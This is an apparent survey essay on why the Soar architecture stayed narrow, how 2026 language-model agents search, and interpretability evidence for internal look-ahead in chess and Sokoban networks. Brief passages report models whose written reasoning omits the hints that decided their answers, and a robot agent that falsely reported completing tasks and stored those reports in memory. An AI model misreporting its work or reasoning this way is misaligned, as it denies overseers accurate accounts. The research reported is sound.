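In the mid-1980s several researchers began to doubt that people act mainly by making plans and carrying them out. At MIT, Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviors, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles, which connected sensors to motors without a central model of the world. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) argued that the real world is too complex, uncertain and immediate for planning to be the main basis for action. They held that people do make plans, but that continually deciding what to do now is more basic. Their program, Pengi, played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees chasing it. Its play looked planned, although it had no explicit model of the game's world.

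Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, went further and wrote that activity doesn't need plans and doesn't necessarily benefit from them. He was replying to Matthew Ginsberg, who had criticized Pengi along with "universal plans", which specify a response to every possible situation. One difficulty with such schemes is that thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a billion situations. A good rule covers many of them at once, but some tasks may not have a small set of good rules. According to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), it is hard or impossible to learn a compact, nearly perfect policy for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. For such puzzles, researchers use learning to guide search rather than replace it.

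Soar's designers could accept much of this critique. Newell also thought that practiced behavior involves almost no search, and TacAir-Soar, the largest Soar application, mostly reacted to the current situation. But if too much planning had caused the stall, systems built to react should have become broader than Soar. Pengi played only one game, and people spent years writing TacAir-Soar's reactions. The critics were right about much of everyday activity, but they had no way for a system to acquire skilled reactions for thousands of different tasks.

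### Perception and noise

Soar received descriptions of the world that were already divided into objects. In Robo-Soar, conventional software turned a camera image into a list of blocks with their positions and orientations, and Soar then decided what a robot arm should do. Robo-Soar solved simple problems, and after failing to pick up a triangular prism, it learned to avoid that failure. Soar's founders acknowledged that this setup left out many of the hard parts of perception, including deciding what to attend to and identifying objects.

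Perception does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Soar lacked broad ability even on tasks that don't require perception, such as algebra, scheduling and answering questions about a text, and language models later gained broad ability by training on text alone.

The related complaint that symbolic systems can't tolerate noise is harder to dismiss. A rule either matches or doesn't, which is partly why the simulated pilots' radio language broke down when humans strayed from the official phrases. The founders also had no well-developed way to represent uncertain knowledge. Sigma later added probabilities, but its demonstrations stayed small, so tolerating noise is not enough to produce breadth. It may still be necessary, because a system that can't handle inconsistent wording and frequent errors can't learn much from ordinary text.

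### The explosion of search

A faster computer helps little with unguided search. Suppose every state offers three moves and Soar examines one new state per decision. At ten decisions per second, it can examine 36,000 states in an hour, enough to try every sequence of up to nine moves. A computer a million times faster would extend this to 21 moves. If Soar instead had rules that cut the average number of moves worth trying from three to 1.5, the original computer could search 23 moves ahead in the same hour.

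*Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) describes a test in which Soar had to measure out 5 units of water with jugs that held 9 and 17. Soar needed more than two million decisions without guidance, but only about 15,000 with a few simple rules, such as not undoing the last action and not returning to an earlier state. Search therefore grows very large mainly when a system lacks knowledge, which leaves the question of why Soar had so little.

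Search has also been very successful in some fields. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that the methods that work best in the long run take advantage of the falling cost of computation, and that two of them, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. Researchers who had tried to build human understanding into chess programs were dismayed when deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. Sutton criticizes the use of hand-built knowledge rather than search, though the essay is sometimes read as a verdict against systems like Soar.

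But chess and Go are unusual because their rules supply the problem space, specifying every state and legal move exactly and defining a win. Sutton's examples show that search can scale within a given space, but not that it can produce the problem space Soar needed for each new task.

### Who supplies the problem space?

Wray and colleagues quote Newell as writing in 1969 that translating a problem from ordinary language into a usable representation "might constitute a substantial part of problem solving". They add that people generally still have to do this translation.

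One study tested whether GPT-4 could define a problem space itself. GPT-4 had to specify the states, operators and goal for several versions of the water-jug puzzle, then review and correct its own definitions. The prompts included Newell's 1980 definition of a problem space and questions based on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, but nothing specific to the task. One version of the puzzle mixed units, with a 4-quart pail and a 9-gallon pail. Another had three jugs instead of two. A third was set on an alien spaceship, where an engineer had to measure out an invented form of energy called "flucotone".

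In each case GPT-4's definition was complete enough for Soar to solve the puzzle by search, once a person had translated it into Soar's language. When Wray and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve the mixed-unit puzzle directly, it correctly converted the 4-quart pail's capacity to one gallon, but then treated the pail as holding four gallons. For the three-jug puzzle, it gave the well-known solution for two jugs and did not use the extra one.

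This is good evidence that formulating a problem was an obstacle separate from searching. Soar's search methods were decades old, and they worked as soon as they had a suitable problem space. But the test covered one family of puzzles, mostly with a single run per condition. GPT-4 solved the spaceship version directly, so it probably recognized the disguised puzzle. Its advice on search was mixed, since it often discouraged emptying a jug, which most interesting water-jug problems require.

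Later work has made parts of this more reliable:

- Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, had language models write the Soar rules themselves. However, the models could consult sample rules for the same water-jug puzzle, and the process started from a complete solution that people had supplied.
- Saraiva and Kirste (2026), in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, gave 2,550 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and controlling rovers to two fairly small open models. The models described 98 to 100 percent of the problems correctly, and a conventional planner did the searching. But people had already defined the actions, so the models had to supply only the objects, starting facts and goals.
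- In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), a language model also writes the formal definitions of the actions, including what each one requires and changes. It starts from a description of every action in words, and it gets feedback based on sample problems and their solutions.

All three tests started from someone's description of the important actions, so they don't show whether a model could find a good problem space for an unfamiliar situation. Soar could sometimes get a problem space from instructions. By 1991 its language program had done this for three simple reasoning tasks, and Rosie, a later Soar agent, learned more than 60 games from instructions. But no version of Soar regularly invented good problem spaces without help.

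This explains why each new task took so much human effort. It doesn't fully explain the lack of breadth, because even a perfect problem space covers only one task. A chess program has had a perfect problem space from the start and can still only play chess.

### Where could the knowledge come from?

Soar's founders relied on knowledge to make a uniform architecture efficient. In 1991 they named two ways to add it, programming and chunking. Programming was slow and required expertise, and Yuan and colleagues still attribute Soar's small number of users to laborious hand-coding. Chunking was automatic, but it mostly stored conclusions that Soar could already reach.

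A general intelligence also needs to learn a great deal from examples and observation. Soar could do this in principle, as the experiments on memorizing words showed, but its founders conceded that it was not yet "a system of choice for doing induction from multiple examples". No one had tried to make it sort unfamiliar things into categories or build a model of its environment by experimenting.

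Rosenbloom's *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* compares architectures such as Soar with generative models, mainly large language models. Cognitive architectures have the richer set of mechanisms. Generative models in their pure form can't search a problem space or keep learning while in use, though Rosenbloom notes that reinforcement learning and prompting a model to reason step by step add limited forms of deliberation. Soar was nevertheless the narrower system, which suggests that breadth doesn't depend mainly on mechanisms.

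Rosenbloom writes that any single generative system has a "huge power advantage" over any individual cognitive system, meaning that it can handle a much wider range of problems. He credits this to the vast amounts of data used in training. Cognitive systems handle few kinds of task because they contain little knowledge, much of it written by hand. He sees no reason in principle why cognitive systems couldn't become as broad, unless doing so required too much computation.

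Rosenbloom helped create Soar, so it is significant that he gives the rival approach this much credit. But his comparison is qualitative, and a language model differs from Soar in almost every respect, so the comparison alone can't show that the source of knowledge was the deciding factor.

The kitchen-tidying agent that Kirk and colleagues described in 2024 is a better test. They kept Soar and replaced most of the human teaching with answers from a language model. Soar's rule matching and decision making had not become more general, so the agent's success without supervision came from the new source of knowledge and the checks on it. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) proposes a similar design and gives the example of asking ChatGPT for a scrambled egg recipe. Previously, a programmer would have had to work out and encode the steps for each dish.

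Some of Soar's difficulties came from missing mechanisms, and the *Introduction* to Soar's manual gives this as the reason for later adding new memories and kinds of learning. But these additions didn't give Soar much knowledge about the world.

Rosenbloom also suggests that pure generative models may need training on an enormous number of combinations because they can't work through combinations internally. In Newell's terms, they would be replacing deliberation with preparation on a scale he had not considered.

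### Computing power, data and fashion

Neural networks already existed in 1991, and they weren't general either. Today's largest language models may have trillions of learned parameters and train on petabytes of data, far more than the computers of that time could handle. Rosenbloom thinks this demand for computation may have helped delay neural networks for years. So Soar didn't lose to a better option available in 1991, and a different design would probably have stalled then too.

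Scarce computing power explains the timing of neural networks' success better than it explains Soar's limits. Computers became vastly faster over the next three decades, but the range of tasks Soar could handle did not grow with them. Extra computation let Soar make decisions faster and store more chunks, but chunking had no good way to turn computation and a large body of text into new knowledge. Sutton argues that researchers should build in only methods that can discover knowledge, and leave out what people have already discovered. This applies to Soar, whose search and chunking were general methods of this kind but whose most capable application depended on thousands of hand-written rules.

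Funding is a weaker explanation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported the work reported in 1991, and the Office of Naval Research supported Wray and colleagues' experiments in 2024. Soar remained a small project, and a larger budget would have bought more knowledge, but people would have had to write most of it under Soar's methods. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades encoding common sense by hand and did not reach general intelligence.

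The group's research policy may have mattered more than fashion. The founders were reluctant to add mechanisms, which led them to study chunking very thoroughly but probably also delayed work on other kinds of learning.

### Ranking the explanations

| Rank | Explanation | Evidence that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge came too slowly | Soar could do more household tasks unaided when a language model supplied the knowledge |
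| 2 | People had to supply the problem spaces | Soar's old search methods worked once GPT-4 had defined the space |
| 3 | There was too little computing power and data | Neural networks were also narrow in 1991, but faster computers did not later make Soar broad |
| 4 | Search explodes | A few simple rules cut two million decisions to 15,000 |
| 5 | Symbols lacked perception and tolerance of noise | Models trained only on text became broad, while Sigma, which handles probabilities, did not |
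| 6 | Thinking is mostly skilled reaction | Pengi did without planning but played only one game |
| 7 | Matching rules costs too much | Systems with 100,000 learned rules did not take on new kinds of task |

The top two reasons are hard to separate because a problem space is itself a kind of knowledge. Slow acquisition of knowledge ranks first because it also covers facts, skills and search control, which a system needs even after someone has defined its problem space. Computing power and data come third because they made a solution possible only for systems that could use them to learn.

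The fifth explanation, intolerance of noise, is the one most likely to be ranked wrongly. Nobody has put a language model's breadth of knowledge into Soar's own rules and then tested Soar without the model. If that version could handle a broad range of tasks, the main problem would have been the source of the knowledge. If it remained brittle, exact symbolic rules would have been a poor way to hold such knowledge, and intolerance of noise would belong near the top.

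## How much explicit search do the AI agents of 2026 use?

Soar's search took place where anyone could inspect it. Every goal, candidate move and trial state was in working memory, and a researcher could count the decisions. A *language model* has no such stack. It is a trained network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, meaning a word or part of a word. A small program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Explicit search, with separate candidates and a test, has to come from the text the model writes or from the software around it. It takes four main forms:

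1. The model tries an approach in its written reasoning, rejects it and goes back.
2. A program collects many attempts at the same problem and selects one with a checker.
3. An outer program keeps a tree or population of partial solutions and calls the model to extend them.
4. An agent acts through software tools, hands parts of the task to other agents, and retries what fails.

The network may also search internally while it computes a token, but that would leave no candidates in the output to count.

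### Backtracking in written reasoning

Suppose a model has to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. It might begin with 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. It tries a few combinations, writes that none of them gives 24, and returns to the original numbers. Then it tries 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6, and finds that 4 × 6 = 24. The states are the numbers still available, the operators are arithmetic steps, and the test is whether the last number is 24. No program manages this process. The model goes back by writing out the earlier state and continuing from there, while the dead end stays in the text.

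Models can learn to search this way without anyone programming them to. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format, but gave it no worked examples of how to search. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

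The written search is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Writing out steps helps models with hard problems, but counting the alternatives in the text can miss what decided the answer.

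### Many attempts and a checker

A program can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers a problem correctly 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But an attempt picked at random is still correct only 5 percent of the time, so the method depends on a checker to identify a correct answer.

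The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the checker has to be. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones, and the program stops at the first answer it accepts. If the model is right on 5 percent of attempts, the accepted answer will be right 84 percent of the time, but if the model is right on only 0.1 percent of attempts, that falls to 9 percent. More attempts don't help, because they also give the checker more wrong answers to accept.

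The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose the model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts at half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 5 percent, but fifty attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

The checker can be a set of tests for programs, or software such as Lean for mathematics, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. When neither is available, a system can attempt the problem many times and take the most common answer. Doing this with 64 attempts per problem raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 71.0 to 86.7 percent. This method works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it helps least on the problems a model finds hardest.

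Another model can act as the checker. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a model to find faults in proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and had the model rewrite the best proofs using the reviews. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition on which the best human score was 90. A learned checker can therefore be good enough for problems of this kind, although it doesn't give the same guarantee as Lean.

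### Trees and populations run by an outer program

Outer search programs come closest to what Newell and Simon meant by heuristic search. An early example was *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023). On the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers, the program had GPT-4 propose next steps and judge how likely each resulting set of numbers was to lead to 24. It then kept the five best sets and repeated the process. This solved 74 percent of the puzzles, compared with 4 percent for a single chain of written reasoning. Training like R1-Zero's later taught models to do much of this search in the text they generate.

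DeepSeek also tried to use tree search in training R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more trials on the branches that have looked best so far. The method was supposed to work as follows:

1. Divide an answer into steps, and have the model propose several continuations at each one.
2. Use a second network, the *value model*, to estimate which partial answers are promising.
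3. Train both networks on the answers that the search finds, then repeat with the improved networks.

A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model can choose among more than 100,000 tokens at each step, which gives over ten billion two-token sequences. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each partial answer, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the judgment of a value model, which was hard to train. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve answers when a good value model was already available, but that using the search to improve a model repeatedly remained a major challenge.

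Tree search succeeded in other systems reported in 2025. In the same month, *rStar-Math* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) reported that four rounds of tree search and training had raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 58.8 to 90.0 percent, though the higher score also relied on search when answering. Each step of reasoning came with Python code, and the system discarded steps whose code didn't run. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, used tree search in training and in answering. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which checks each step and shows what remains to be proved.

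In both cases a computer could test partial solutions, whereas DeepSeek had to rely on a neural network to score unfinished text. This is probably the main reason the outcomes differed, although the systems also differed in size, training data and much else.

Tree search has also improved models' answers without new training. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly chooses between asking a model for a new answer and asking it to improve an existing one. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct answer to 23 percent of the puzzles with repeated sampling and 27.5 percent with this method. A version that combined several models reached over 30 percent. But when that version had to choose two answers to submit, its score fell to about 20 percent, because it often failed to select the correct answers it had found.

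*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of complete candidates instead of a tree of partial ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applies this method to computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far, has a language model change them, runs and scores the new versions, and stores them for later rounds. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

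AlphaEvolve's search is a descendant of the hill climbing that Soar did on the eight puzzle, and it depends just as much on a score that someone provides. Soar's operator could slide one tile, while AlphaEvolve's operator is a language model that can rewrite part of a program in a way that is likely to make sense. Fan and Lan also describe two systems, ADAS and AFlow, that apply this kind of search to the design of agents. Both systems propose a new workflow, measure how well it does on a set of tasks, and use the result to choose the next design.

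### Agents that plan, delegate and retry

An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a plan and requests an action, such as running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next. It can also start *subagents*, copies of itself that work on part of the task and report back. Nobody has to write a search procedure, because the model chooses which approaches to try, when to give up on one, and how to check the results.

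The best-documented example from mathematics is an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic described how an employee who was not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of programs, made thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens.

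Claude showed that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6 percent, but it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other subagents then looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result, and proved it again from scratch. Claude and another employee also produced a version of the proof that passed Lean's checks.

This was search, but with very few candidates compared with chess machines such as Hitech. The successful idea combined several existing results, including a paper from 2000, so much of the work was knowing the literature and noticing that the results fitted together. On Newell's chart of knowledge against search, the system would be very high on the knowledge axis and not especially far along the search axis. A single case can't establish that deeper work on a few ideas beats a broad survey of many,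 and the second session may have benefited from the failures of the first.

Much less is known about how the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was found. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve three true-or-false variables. Trying every assignment of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ trials, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid this exponential growth. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. According to the accompanying statement on the result's origin, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input. The statement doesn't specify whether one agent or many produced those tokens, how many approaches failed, or whether an outer program guided the work.

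We can't tell from a token count alone how much an agent searched, because fourteen million tokens could be one very long line of reasoning or 1,400 separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. But the total is less than half of what Claude used for the result on the zeros, so a harder-sounding problem did not necessarily require more search.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was on a larger scale. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth motion breaks down, in finite time. OpenAI claims that 10,000 of its AI agents solved the problem (TechSpot, 2026). According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first ones started, and putting it into Lean took another 17 hours. If all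 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century.

OpenAI had set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, so it was also searching for a problem they could solve. The company had started after hearing rumors that two of these problems had been solved. By then, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related work, using both Claude and OpenAI's models, and had made a breakthrough on August 15. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI sent its first prompt only after the company had received information about their work. Even a rumor that a problem can be solved is valuable search control, because a system can use it to direct effort where success is likely. The 88 hours therefore don't measure how much search the problem would take without such information.

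In November, people and AI divided the work differently. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about the proof. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. In Newell's terms, Alpöge did much of the work of finding a problem space, and Claude then did most of the work inside it. This is one participant's account of a collaboration that lasted weeks, so the real division may have been less clear.

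A reliable checker also made it possible to verify a proof too long for anyone to referee by reading. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs, which confirmed every step. Most tasks that people give to agents have no such checker, so results from mathematics are a poor guide to how well large-scale search would work on, for example, a business decision.

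### How these agents compare with Soar

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers and colleagues described language-model agents in terms borrowed from Soar and its relatives. An agent has the same main kinds of memory as the current Soar, and in each cycle it proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. This was a way to organize existing systems and suggest new ones, and it didn't test whether agents built this way perform better. The correspondence is close for some parts of Soar and poor for others:

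| Part | Soar | A typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Objects and links in working memory | The text the model is currently given, plus notes and files |
| Operator | An action that rules propose and preferences select | A tool call or reasoning step that the model writes |
| Test | A rule that recognizes the goal | Software tests, a proof checker, another agent or the model's own judgment |
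| Impasse | Soar detects automatically that its preferences don't settle a choice | A tool reports an error, or the model writes that it is stuck |
| Subgoal | Soar creates one for each impasse and removes it when the choice no longer depends on it | The model decides to add an item to its plan or start a subagent |
| Stored result | A rule with conditions traced from the reasoning | A note, a record of past work or a piece of code |

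In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had a language model control a simulated household robot with an arm. They asked the model to put objects on a shelf or swap two of them. It could look around, move to a location, grab an object, place it, write on a scratchpad and search its memories of earlier tasks.

The robot's state is the least like Soar's. After the robot grabs a mug, no program updates a record of where the mug is, so the model has to work that out from the text of earlier tool calls and their results. The programmer doesn't have to design a representation, but other software has no record to check for consistency.

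Its operators are more familiar, since each tool has conditions and effects, like an operator in a planner. The "grab" tool, for example, fails if the robot is already holding something, and reports the reason. The only search algorithm in the system is inside the tool for moving. After the language model chooses a destination, this tool finds a route across a map using A*, a standard heuristic search algorithm from the 1960s.

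Soar and language models differ most in how they handle impasses. Soar can't ignore one, but a language model always produces a next token, so missing knowledge doesn't stop it. Shaji and colleagues did not require the robot to replan after a failure. It sometimes replanned unprompted, but it also reported success on tasks it had not completed and sometimes failed to carry out a series of instructions.

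Such a mistake can also affect later tasks. The robot ends each task by storing a report in its long-term memory, which includes what it did and its assessment of whether it succeeded. In a later task, it can look up reports whose descriptions resemble that of the new task, so a false report of success could guide what it does. Soar's chunks can be wrong too, but their conditions come from facts that the reasoning used, whereas the robot retrieves a report because its wording is similar. The example that Shaji and colleagues print used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. Current models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a better model would not change how the system stores its reports.

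### Soar's missing combination

Fan and Lan looked systematically for Soar's mechanisms in current agents. They compared the ten older architectures with eight general software frameworks for agents and 42 more specialized systems, and recorded which parts of each mechanism had reappeared. They did not count a shared label as a match. A saved checkpoint, for instance, preserves an agent's state, but it counts as a Soar subgoal only if a particular kind of failure creates it and the work inside it is kept separate.

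They found most of the pieces of Soar's response to an impasse, but in different systems:

- PALADIN classifies the errors that tools report and uses the type of error to choose a way to recover.
- Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run, branch off and try something else without losing the original.
- Reflexion and AgentHER use failed attempts to change how the agent behaves later.

None of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed had the whole chain, in which a typed impasse opens an isolated substate, the substate returns a definite result, and the system compiles that result, along with the conditions that made it valid, into something reusable. They think this is partly because separate components handle different steps. One program classifies the error, another proposes a fix, and a third stores the lesson. A fix can then alter the agent's state before anything has confirmed the diagnosis,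 and a stored lesson may not include the conditions under which it is safe to reuse.

The finding has several limits. Fan and Lan stopped adding systems on July 26, 2026, and the field changes quickly. They don't claim to have found every relevant system. A single coder made the provisional ratings, and a second person had not yet repeated them. One of the six combinations they originally listed as missing already existed in GraSP, a system that chooses among stored skills, checks each step and replans when repairs fail. Their list also leaves out the recommendation program CogRec, which has the combination because it runs on Soar, so the gap concerns agents built on other software.

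Fan and Lan also do not claim that filling the gap would improve performance. None of the published accounts of the mathematical results mentions anything like chunking, and an agent that has to solve a problem only once has little reason to compile the solution. The combination should matter more for an agent that does similar work every day and keeps meeting the same obstacles. Fan and Lan propose testing this by adding the mechanism to an existing agent while keeping the model, tools and budget the same. They would count it as a failure if the agent misdiagnosed its problems, corrupted the task it was supposed to return to, or repeated its old mistakes as often as before.

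## Do trained neural networks search internally?

Explicit search leaves a record in the text that agents write and the software that runs them. The network itself might also search while it computes a single move or word. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, to improve the network's outputs, but nobody chooses the procedure the network ends up using. Researchers study the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from each input, to find out whether that procedure includes search.

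### What would count as internal search?

Suppose a chess network sacrifices a knight and delivers checkmate on its next move. It might have chosen the sacrifice by recognition, having learned that sacrifices tend to work when the pieces stand in this pattern. It might have used *look-ahead* along a single line, computing the opponent's reply and the checkmate, and choosing the sacrifice because it leads there. Or it might have followed several lines, compared where they lead, and played the first move of the best one. Only this last method is search in the ordinary sense.

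A network therefore searches internally if it meets three conditions:

1. It represents several candidate actions or futures.
2. It evaluates them by what they would lead to.
3. Its choice depends causally on the evaluation, so changing the evaluation changes what the network does.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search in much the same way and distinguishes it from having a *plan*, which is only a sequence of future actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test, under which a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. A network could pass this test by repeatedly revising one plan.

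### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as a move the network will make later. Researchers train it on activations recorded from thousands of inputs. If it predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain that information. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the answer itself. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights.

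However, a network may contain information it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan to produce them.

Interventions can show whether the network uses the information. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two nearly identical inputs, such as chess positions that differ by one pawn, and copy an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes sharply, the network was relying on what that activation contained. Researchers can also set an activation to zero (*ablation*) or push it in a chosen direction (*steering*).

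### Strong chess without tree search

Playing strength alone is weak evidence of whether a network searches internally. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to play chess with no tree search. They took ten million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained the network to predict these estimates.

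The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have memorized its way there, since most games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with ratings on a separate scale, and tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles:

| Program | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
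|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's move-choosing network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Tree search still made a large difference. By the usual rating formula, Leela's network alone would score only about 4 percent against Leela with 400 simulations.

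The new network's play also depended partly on search. An outer program gave it each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and played the one with the highest score, which amounts to a search one move deep. And the network had learned from answers that Stockfish found by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from Leela's developers, describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. In Newell's terms, this turned years of deliberation into preparation, much as chunking turned the results of Soar's searches into rules.

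The experiment shows that a network can play very well without a program that searches a tree of moves, but it doesn't show whether the network's own layers look ahead.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this question using Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but they studied only the network that proposes moves. They chose 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

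The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for the third move's destination, counting both players' moves, with those from a second position. In the tenth layer, this weakened the network's preference for the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations for other squares had much smaller effects, except for the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed.

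They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. They cut it by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

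This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play and in puzzles chosen because they were likely to need it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did test this, using 609 puzzles in which Leela's network gave two moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead. Cruz also found information in the network about the fifth and seventh moves, although it was weak for the seventh.

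But the network handled different kinds of position differently. One component mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the next move landed on a different square, especially if that move gave checkmate. The component responded to this pattern both early and late in a line, which suggests a reusable mechanism limited to particular patterns. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

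Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer of the network would choose. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. The network showed the same signs of look-ahead on these puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had found. But its last layers favored safer moves, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from safer moves recovered the winning move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

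Sandmann and colleagues also had the network rate the position after each of the two moves. In 97 percent of these puzzles, it gave the winning move the better rating. A program that tried both moves and compared the ratings would usually have chosen correctly, but the network didn't do this internally. Look-ahead influences its choice, but learned habits can outweigh it.

### Routes through a Sokoban level

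The best evidence for internal search comes from much smaller networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks have about a million parameters and learned from rewards, without being given a model of the game's rules or examples of search. They are *recurrent*, meaning they keep some of their activations from one step to the next and can continue working on a plan.

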